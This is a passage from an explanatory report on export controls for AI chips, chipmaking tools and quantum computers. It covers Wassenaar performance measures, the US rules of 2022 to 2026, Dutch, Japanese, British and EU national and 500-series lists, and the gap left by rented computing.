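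Because the threshold follows the market, it cannot keep a foreign army below any fixed level of computing for long. A weapons laboratory that needed a 10 WT machine for a simulation could not buy one without a licence in 2014, but could by 2016 or 2017. The control delays access to a given level of computing, and is most useful against a buyer who always needs the newest machine.

American law adds a further delay, because a 1998 defence act requires the president to report to Congress 60 days before raising the threshold for a middle group of destinations that are neither close partners nor under embargo. The Commerce Department sent the report on 70 WT in January 2023, and the new threshold took effect on 14 March, 15 months after the plenary. The United States also kept a much lower threshold of its own for anti-terrorism controls. Until 2006 this was 6 Mtops, about the speed of an Intel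 386, a 1980s desktop processor. Officials then converted it to 0.00001 WT.

The thresholds for know-how are lower than those for computers, because someone who knows how to build a fast computer can build many. In 2014 the list covered computers above 8 WT, but it covered software and technology for developing computers starting just above 1 WT. Hong Kong is not a member of the Arrangement but uses the same measure. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, as amended in 2025, sets a threshold of 24 WT for software to develop computers.

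### What APP leaves out

APP suited the computers that worried governments in 2005. A simulation of an explosion or of the air around a missile runs in millions of small steps, and rounding errors can build up from one step to the next, so engineers want all 16 digits.

AI models can work with far fewer bits per number. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, and small errors in individual numbers have little effect on the total. Developers therefore train models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and often run them with 8-bit numbers or 4-bit ones, which can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip designer can fit many more arithmetic units into the same space.

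The next table shows how much one operation counts under each measure, compared with a 64-bit operation. It leaves out APP's weights for the type of processor. The last column covers total processing performance (TPP), the American measure for AI chips.

| Length of number | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
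| 4 bits | 0.38 | 0 | 0.063 |

AI depends on the short operations that officials removed from the measure in 2005 because those operations made cheap processors look too powerful. Under the old measure, they would have added substantially to an AI chip's rating. Under APP, processors that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic have a rate of zero, however many are combined.

The list also covers "neural computers" of any speed (entry 4.A.4). But the term refers to devices whose hardware imitates neurons by changing the connections among its own parts. An ordinary AI chip probably does not qualify, because it stores a model's connections as numbers in memory and does arithmetic on them.

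### October 2022: speed and links between chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced new export controls without waiting for the Wassenaar states to agree on a new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090, which covers certain high-performance chips, and entry 4A090, which covers computers and other assemblies that contain them. These entries were unilateral, despite their Wassenaar-style numbers. The bureau undertook to replace them if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology.

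The rule required a licence to send these items to China, and officials would refuse most applications by default. The bureau argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

A chip had to meet two conditions to come under 3A090:

- **Speed.** The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800.
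- **Interconnect.** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, apart from certain memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations lets officials compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second (600 × 8) or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). If a chip can work at more than one length, the highest result counts. Manufacturers must use the highest speed they claim in a manual or brochure, excluding figures for "sparse" data, which are higher because the chip skips some of the zeros.

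The interconnect condition was included because training a large AI model depends on fast links between chips. No single chip can do the training in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip with slow links spends more of its time waiting for those results.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, narrowly met both conditions. It does about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a version of the faster H100 with slower links, called the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 met the interconnect condition, so 3A090 did not cover them.

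This was legal, and an entry that requires "all of the following" makes it easy, because the manufacturer only has to give up the feature its customers will miss least. In this case, customers could make up for much of the loss by writing software that exchanged data less often, or did so while the chips were calculating.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that chips not covered by the entry "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it dropped the interconnect condition, which had exempted chips with slower links.

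Exporters had also complained that there were several ways to calculate a chip's speed under the first rule. The bureau replaced the old product of speed and bit length with a more exact version, total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets normally count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. An exporter can usually apply the formula by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

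If TPP had been the only test, buyers could have ordered several smaller chips instead of one large one, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 have the same total as one with 4,800. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with non-planar transistors. A small chip made with a modern process has a high density even if its total speed is modest.

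| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it matches any one row. Suppose three data-centre chips all have a TPP of 1,600. The first, at 250 square millimetres, has a density of 6.4 and comes under 3A090.a with the most powerful chips. The second, at 400 square millimetres, has a density of 4 and comes under 3A090.b. The third, at 600 square millimetres, has a density of about 2.7 and needs no licence under this entry. A designer can still avoid the control by spreading the same performance over a larger chip, but larger chips cost more to make.

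The entry exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption was meant to cover ordinary consumer products, and the bureau asked for advice on how to draw the line better. It did not cover Nvidia's fastest gaming graphics card at the time, the RTX 4090, which does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so has a TPP of about 5,280. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China.

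For chips like that one, and for data-centre chips under 3A090.b, the rule offered a lighter procedure: the exporter could notify the bureau before shipping to China and go ahead if officials raised no objection within 25 days. The procedure did not cover military customers.

The rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including many where the bureau expected to approve most applications. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It also applied the requirement to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they wanted the chips delivered.

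Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the third row of the table. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the fourth row. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory repeatedly. Memory speed often limits how fast the chip can run the model, leaving much of its arithmetic capacity unused. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every threshold in 3A090.

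### The same chips under both measures

Nvidia's H100 shows how far apart the two measures are. By the company's published figures, the version for large servers does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second in its general arithmetic units. If it counts as a vector processor, its APP is:

0.9 × 34 ≈ 31 WT

This is less than half the threshold of 70 WT. The figure may be lower, because Nvidia's chips handle numbers in groups of 32, and the Wassenaar definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold 64. With the weight of 0.3, the APP is about 10 WT. The figure may also be higher, because the chip has special units that multiply whole tables of numbers and reach about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Counting these at the higher weight gives about 60 WT, which is still below the threshold. The choice of method would have mattered more under the threshold of 29 WT, which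 American law kept until March 2023.

For AI work the chip is much faster. It does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, without the allowance for sparse data:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The density is about 19, which is also more than three times the highest limit in the table.

The B300, which Nvidia announced in 2025, has very little 64-bit capacity because its designers used the space on the chip for circuits that process shorter numbers. It does about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second and up to about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

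| | H100 | B300 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit operations per second, in trillions | 34 | 1.3 | – |
| APP with a weight of 0.9 | 31 WT | 1.2 WT | 70 WT |
| APP with a weight of 0.3 | 10 WT | 0.4 WT | 70 WT |
| Fastest AI arithmetic, in trillions per second | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | – |
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 | 4,800 |

TPP rises almost fourfold from one chip to the other, while APP falls by a factor of about 26. A computer with a single B300 would have been under the 2010 Wassenaar threshold.

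Buyers seldom use these chips singly, and APP also applies to groups of processors that share memory through hardware. Eight H100s in one server would have an APP of 82 WT with the lower weight and 245 WT with the higher, so the Wassenaar entry covers the server if their links count as sharing memory. Eight B300s would reach only about 9 WT even with the higher weight, which is too low to be covered. As designers give up 64-bit arithmetic, the entry is covering fewer of the machines that matter most for AI.

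Both measures describe a theoretical peak that no real program reaches, and neither depends on what the computer is used for. TPP is a poor guide to a chip's value for scientific simulation, because a chip can have a high TPP and hardly any 64-bit capacity. A government worried about both weapons design and AI needs both measures, or similar ones.

### January 2026: case-by-case review for some chips

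The Wassenaar states kept raising their threshold as computers improved, but the United States kept its own at 4,800. By 2025 the best AI chips scored more than ten times that figure. Pressure for change came through licensing policy. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

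The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It did not take any chip off the list. Exporters still need a licence, but for some chips officials now consider each application on its merits and no longer start from a presumption that they will refuse it. The chip must be below two limits:

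- a TPP of 21,000;
- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, meaning the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its main memory.

This table uses the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

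The limit of 21,000 is less than half a per cent above the MI325X, which suggests that officials chose the products first and the number afterwards. The memory limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed in a test based on arithmetic alone. It also brings back one of the quantities that American officials thought too hard to define in 2006. The new definition counts all the memory a chip can reach, wherever it is, unless the chip's interconnect figure already includes it. This prevents a designer from leaving memory out of the total by moving it to another part of the board.

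The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions as well. The main ones are:

- **American supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **A cap on volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s to American users, it could export up to 200,000.
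- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips' performance there before they leave. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customers.** The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, or be involved in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must have procedures to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely, and must describe its physical security.
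- **Remote users.** The exporter must give the bureau a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The presumption of refusal still applies to applications without the required certification, shipments to China from a third country, and sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States to avoid this presumption. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) pointed out that the US government also raised tariffs at the same time on imported chips with the same performance thresholds. The tariffs let it collect money on chips that stop in the country only for testing.

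Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year. Its reasoning had changed since 2022, when it presented such chips mainly as a military danger. The supply conditions and the volume cap are meant to keep China's computing capacity behind America's, and they would make little sense if the only aim were to keep the chips from the Chinese army.

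The conditions on customers are the weakest part of the 2026 rule, because a US laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export but cannot check who will use it later in China. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of merging military and civilian research made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses, and that this weakened controls that depended on what the exporter knew. Under the 2026 rule, exporters must still confirm that their chips are not for restricted uses, and they have to rely largely on what the Chinese buyer tells them.

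## Why were recent controls on chips and chipmaking tools adopted outside the Wassenaar consensus?

When the United States created an export control entry for AI chips in October 2022, it promised to replace the entry if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology. The Wassenaar members have not adopted any. Japan, Britain, the EU and others have instead written controls on chips, chipmaking tools and quantum computers into their own laws, often in nearly identical words. European officials mostly blame Russia, which can block any change to the Wassenaar list. Russia's veto explains much of this, but the American controls targeted China, and the members would probably have struggled to agree on them even without Russia.

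### What the members have agreed on since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and several other governments stopped most exports of Wassenaar-listed items to Russia. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia still has a vote on the list that other members use to restrict exports to it.

The members still amended the list each December, but they agreed on fewer changes. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the regimes made few changes in 2024 because members had difficulty agreeing "as a result of the behaviour of Russia". Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) likewise describes regimes that could no longer adapt to rapid technological change.

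The entry numbers in the EU's 2025 update show which additions the regimes agreed on. A 0 after the letter indicates Wassenaar, and a 3 indicates the Australia Group. Numbers from 500 up, known as the 500 series, mark items that go beyond what the regimes agreed by consensus. The examples below come from Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

| Entry | Subject | Agreed in a regime? |
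|---|---|---|
| 1C002.c.1.a | Nickel alloys for gas turbine engines | Yes, Wassenaar |
| 1C002.c.2 | Making metal powder with ultrasound | Yes, Wassenaar |
| 2B352.j | Peptide synthesisers | Yes, Australia Group |
| 1C513 | Powders of high-entropy alloys or refractory metals | No |
| 2B510 | 3D printers for metal | No |
| 3A501.a.15 | Chips that work at extremely low temperatures | No |
| 3A501.a.16 | Certain other integrated circuits | No |

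The two Wassenaar changes in the table amended a decades-old entry on metal alloys. In December 2025, members again mostly revised old entries, such as those on lasers and cameras. Members have still been able to agree on updates to old entries, but they have mostly failed to reach consensus on quantum computing, advanced chips and the tools that make them.

Outsiders cannot count the proposals Russia blocked, because the negotiations are confidential and most public accounts come from governments and law firms in countries that oppose Russia. Russia's arms makers need foreign chips and machine tools, so it has an obvious motive to block controls on them. But other members could also have had objections they did not state, since a government that did not want to restrict its toolmakers' sales would have no reason to say so if Russia was going to block the proposal anyway.

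### Why China was a harder case for the Arrangement

The Arrangement is not supposed to target any state, but the American rule of October 2022 applied mainly to China. A Wassenaar entry could have made the same goods subject to a licence everywhere, but each government would still have decided for itself whether to allow their sale to China.

Some members also had more to lose than others. Japanese and Dutch companies sold large numbers of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, while most other members made few or none. The United States took months to persuade just those two governments to adopt similar controls. Taiwan, where the largest contract chipmaker is based, is not a member, so even a unanimous decision would not have applied to it.

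### A gap in the entry on lithography

A chip factory builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the film from the areas the pattern leaves open. Other machines inspect the wafer for defects. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and the factory needs good equipment for every step. Only a few companies make the best machines, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

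The Wassenaar list covered lithography machines well before 2022. In the edition of December 2022, entry 3.B.1.f applies to a machine for processing wafers if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. The list gives a formula for the second test:

Smallest feature = (wavelength × K) ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that stands for the rest of the printing process. The list sets K at 0.35.

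ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the first test covers them. The next best type, called immersion lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. This raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35:

(193 × 0.35) ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

An immersion machine therefore misses the Wassenaar threshold by about five nanometres, but factories can use it to make much finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns.

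In October 2023 the United States changed K to 0.25 in its own version of the entry. This lowered the calculated value for the same machine to about 36 nanometres, well within the limit of 45. Older "dry" machines, which use no water and have a numerical aperture of about 0.93, came out at 52 nanometres and stayed outside the limit. The members never made this change together, so the Wassenaar entry left immersion machines to national controls.

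### The United States, Japan and the Netherlands

The American rule of October 2022 restricted tools as well as chips. An exporter needed a licence to send any item subject to American export law to a factory in China if it knew that the factory would use the item to make any of these:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or from a production process of 16/14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM memory chips with a half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines, of 18 nanometres or less;
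- NAND flash memory chips with 128 or more layers.

American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support such production, even if the equipment was foreign. An American engineer could no longer service a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory without permission.

The rule put American toolmakers at a disadvantage as long as their foreign competitors could keep selling. The US government therefore pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales too. On 23 July 2023, Japan added 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection to its control list. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered certain immersion lithography machines and deposition equipment. Neither government named China in its list. Japan required licences for all destinations but made them easier to get for 42 countries and regions,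 not including China.

The Dutch rule covered immersion machines that could align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres (the overlay error). ASML could still sell slightly less precise immersion machines without a Dutch licence.

The United States widened its own controls that autumn. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the new rule covered more kinds of equipment from 17 November 2023 and extended the licence requirements for China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

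The 2023 rule also covered some Dutch machines that the Netherlands had left uncontrolled. American export law normally applies to a foreign product sent to China only if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. For immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, the rule lowered this threshold to zero if the machine was going to an advanced factory in China, so a single American component could bring a Dutch-built machine under American law. The rule made an exception if the exporting country had its own control on the machine.

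In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to these machines, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them. The Dutch government describes its controls as its own national security decisions, while Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* attributes the restrictions on ASML to American pressure. Both accounts can be true, because the American rule gave the Dutch a strong reason to adopt a control if they wanted to make the licensing decisions themselves.

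### Britain's entries of 2024

Britain added export controls on chips and quantum technology from 1 April 2024. Their entry numbers begin with PL, which marks them as national controls. Entry PL9013, in the UK's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, covers several unrelated products, including chips for very low temperatures and certain scanning electron microscopes.

Negotiators tried to control the microscopes used to reverse-engineer chips without controlling those used in chip factories. An engineer can take a competitor's chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the design. This requires a microscope that takes very large images and stitches them together almost without error. The entry covers machines that, among other conditions, store images of more than 200 million pixels and stitch them with an overlap of less than 50 nanometres. Chip factories use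 similar microscopes to find defects, so a note exempts machines designed to accept the standard carriers in which factories move their wafers.

The same entry covers integrated circuits that can exchange data with chips other than certain memory chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, if they meet its further conditions. The United States had dropped this threshold about six months earlier. Chips with slower links, such as Nvidia's H800, fall below it.

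For quantum computers, Britain and several other governments set a threshold at 34 qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and present-day qubits make frequent errors. The entries therefore combine the number of working, connected qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation called a controlled-NOT. The American version has eight steps:

| Number of qubits | Covered if the error rate is at or below |
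|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Under this entry, a quantum computer with an error rate of 0.3 per cent needs no licence if it has 150 qubits, but does if it has 400. The governments have not explained why the controls start at 34 qubits. A large conventional server can store the full state of 34 qubits in about 275 gigabytes of memory (2³⁴ numbers of 16 bytes each), so it can still simulate a machine just above the threshold. The governments probably set the limit with future machines in mind.

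### The American reward for matching controls

In September 2024 the United States adopted its own controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other new technologies. The controls applied to almost all destinations, including allies. The same rule created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC) that lets companies export these items without individual licences to countries with equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a table of eligible countries for each item.

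Finland used this route quickly. Its new export control act took effect on 15 September 2024, and the United States added Finland to the eligible list two days later, according to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The ministry presented the law as a way both to manage risky exports and to keep Finland's access to other countries' advanced technology. A Finnish quantum laboratory, for example, could now buy listed American equipment with less paperwork.

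This system has some of the effects of an export control regime, though it has no treaty, secretariat or vote. Governments that copy the shared entries can trade more easily with one another, and Russia cannot block this. But the American government alone decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, and it can change the table without consulting anyone.

### National lists within the EU

Finland could act alone because Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets member states require licences for unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Germany also introduced national controls on new technologies. According to a German Bundestag paper, some member states planned to use a common numbering system based on the EU list so that exporters could compare the national entries.

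The Finnish list was unusual in covering the processors used for AI. Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024) gives an English version, in which one paragraph of entry 3A901.c covers chips whose different kinds of arithmetic unit have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. A note names graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), among others. If Finland calculates TPP as the United States does, its limit is looser than the American limit of 4,800.

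One member state can also apply another's list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) explains that the Commission publishes the national lists so that other member states can use them under Article 10. Suppose a dealer in Portugal wants to sell AI chips to a company in Central Asia. Finland's list covers the chips, but neither the EU list nor any Portuguese list does. The dealer does not automatically need a licence, but Article 10 lets the Portuguese authorities require one on the basis of the Finnish entry if they inform the dealer that the chips may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

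This procedure depends on officials hearing about the sale in time. It also leaves exporters in neighbouring countries with different obligations, so a buyer can look for a seller in the country with the weakest rules. By July 2026 the Commission's compilation contained lists from three states, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Dutch entries mostly covered equipment for making and measuring chips, while the Spanish ones ranged from quantum computers to surveillance systems and ammonium nitrate.

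### The EU's 500 series

The European Commission called for uniform EU controls in a white paper on 24 January 2024. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November 2025, after the Parliament and the Council did not object.

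The 500 series replaced many of the national entries with one list for all 27 EU countries. It covers quantum computers, the amplifiers and cooling systems they need, equipment for depositing and etching thin films, certain lithography machines and parts for EUV lithography. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, lists quantum technology, electron microscopes, dry etching equipment and some metal printers among the items that moved from the Finnish list to the European one. GPUs and TPUs were still on the Finnish list in July 2026.

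A common list also makes it harder for a foreign government to pressure member states one at a time. Holland High Tech describes this as one of the Commission's aims and cites the Dutch experience over ASML. However, member states still decide on individual licences, so the Dutch government still allows or refuses ASML's exports, and Washington or Beijing will still complain to it. National lists also remain in force, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* advises exporters to check both the EU and national lists.

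Britain made parallel changes. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* describes both updates. The British list of December 2025 gives metal printers the same number as the EU list, 2B510. Britain had no legal duty to follow the EU's numbering, so the match is good evidence that the two coordinated their texts.

### Did the members agree on these items or not?

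The Commission and the University of Liège appear to give conflicting descriptions of the 500 series. The Commission refers to commitments that EU countries made as Wassenaar members, while the university describes items that EU member states endorsed although the regimes could not agree on them unanimously.

The EU countries that belong to the Arrangement promised to control the items, but the Arrangement as a whole did not adopt them. The Commission acknowledges this in its memorandum, which refers to commitments that "have not yet been added to the control list" of the Arrangement. Adoption requires a decision of the plenary, which needs the agreement of all 42 members.

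The Commission had a legal reason for its wording. Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation lets it amend the list by delegated act only in conformity with obligations and commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted as members of the export control regimes or by ratifying treaties. If the promises did not count as such commitments, the Commission would have needed the Parliament and the Council to pass new legislation. The dual-use regulation took almost five years to pass, from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 to adoption in May 2021.

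Covington describes this use of Article 17(1) as a way around the impasse. The legal argument is that the article mentions "commitments" as well as obligations and does not expressly require a unanimous plenary decision. The Parliament and the Council could have blocked the regulation but did not. The European Commission repeated this interpretation of the article in a later report on its delegated powers. It counted seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025 that kept the list in line with regime decisions and the additional commitments.

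The interpretation has weaknesses. The phrase "accepted as members" of a regime naturally suggests decisions the regime has taken. If a promise among some of its members is enough, the 27 governments could add almost any item and call it a Wassenaar commitment. Cyprus also cannot have accepted anything as a member, because it is not in the Arrangement. The Commission says that all the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and it may have included the word "also" partly for this reason. A company that lost a contract because of a 500-series entry could raise these points in court.

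### The updates of late 2026

The EU used the same method again in 2026. Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, distinguishes the regimes' 2025 decisions from the EU's additional controls. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 brought both into force on 20 November 2026.

The largest group of additions concerns chipmaking. Entry 3B501 now includes more equipment for EUV lithography and its masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. It also covers machines that clean wafers one at a time and equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, according to AEB. Chipmakers are interested in these two metals for the smallest wires because copper loses much of its advantage as a conductor in wires only a few nanometres wide. Another addition, 3D printing equipment for energetic materials such as explosives, had been on Spain's national list that summer.

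The update also expanded entry 3A501, which covers electronic components. The Brussels Times reported that it now includes chips with one or more digital processing units. That phrase alone would cover the controller in a washing machine, so whether a chip needs a licence depends on the entry's performance thresholds. Neither The Brussels Times nor AEB gives those thresholds, which are listed in Annex I. The phrase closely resembles the Finnish entry's "digital processor units", so the EU entry probably also measures AI chips by TPP, though its threshold may differ from Finland's 6,000.

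This table shows how the choice of measure affects four Nvidia chips. Each entry has further conditions, so a chip that meets one test does not necessarily need a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | At least 4,800 (US) | At least 6,000 (Finland, 2024) | Links of at least 600 GB/s (UK, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 64 | Yes | No | No |
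| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few European companies make processors of this kind, so the entry will mainly affect businesses that resell or move them. A dealer in Rotterdam who wants to send a used AI server to Kazakhstan now has to check both the EU entry and American law, which still applies to most such chips after they leave the United States. The dealer may need licences from both the Dutch and American governments.

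Britain's own update, the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026, is due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In the notice reprinted by Mr. Sanctions, officials listed the changes agreed in the regimes separately from those on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. They attributed the second group to Britain's "wider international commitments" and did not connect it to the Arrangement. No such connection is needed, because British ministers can add national controls under domestic law without a provision like Article 17(1).

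### Where should governments agree on future controls?

One option is to repair the Arrangement. Its supporters can point out that no other body has the same reach. It has 42 member governments, including India, Turkey, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina, and many non-members copy its lists. A control that only a few rich countries adopt leaves out producers and trading centres elsewhere. Members also still share information on refused licences and agree on ordinary technical changes, and a break-up would put both at risk. They could agree more easily on new entries if each one expired after a few years unless everyone renewed it, as with the old 64-bit limit on encryption.

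The main objection is that any change to the rules also requires consensus. Russia could veto majority voting, its own suspension or an expiry clause, just as it can veto a new entry. Other members could leave and found a new body, much as CoCom's members replaced that committee in the 1990s, but some might not join. India, for example, has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia. Waiting for relations with Russia to improve would preserve the membership, but chips could advance several generations in the meantime.

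One option is a regime of chip-producing states. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany make most of the equipment and components that an advanced chip factory cannot easily replace. A group this small could meet often and include experts who know the machines. Taiwan could take part, at least informally. The members could also agree on licensing policy, which the Wassenaar states leave to each government. Without such an agreement, two countries with identical control lists can still undercut each other. If Japan refuses to sell an etching machine to a factory, for example, the control achieves little when the Netherlands or South Korea then approves the sale of a similar one.

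These are also the countries whose companies earn the most from Chinese customers. A smaller group would remove the Russian veto, but any producer could still refuse to join, and the absence of one important producer could undermine the control. An openly anti-Chinese regime would also invite retaliation. Holland High Tech notes that China restricts exports of critical minerals, which European factories need. These risks help explain why the governments have so far preferred to add matching entries to their national control lists, which each can present as its own general security measure.

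The United States can act quickly through its own export rules, which reach factories in countries that have adopted no controls because so many chips and machines contain American technology. These rules can also lead an ally to introduce its own control, as the zero-content rule for lithography machines did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went further and warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system, while the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot threaten comparable penalties.

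Allies object that this lets Washington make decisions about their trade. In late November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded to an American bill that could restrict ASML's sales by insisting that the EU's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Repeated use of such rules also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their products, which would gradually weaken the rules.

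American policy can also change quickly. In January 2026 the United States began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, after treating chips of that class as too dangerous to sell there for more than three years. A Dutch minister who had restricted ASML's exports partly at American request then had to explain to the company why it should keep losing Chinese orders when Nvidia might be allowed to sell to China.

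## Can export controls reach rented computing and AI model weights?

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines apply when somebody ships an item or hands it over. A Chinese company that rents AI chips in a Malaysian data centre receives no hardware, and the data centre still owns the chips. The company sends its data and programs to Malaysia over the internet, the chips do the calculations there, and the company gets back the results, which may include a finished AI model.

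In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took a similar view of software on American servers. Foreigners could use it remotely as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

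This became a serious gap once the United States began to control chips because of the AI models people could train on them. A developer can train a model on chips without owning them.

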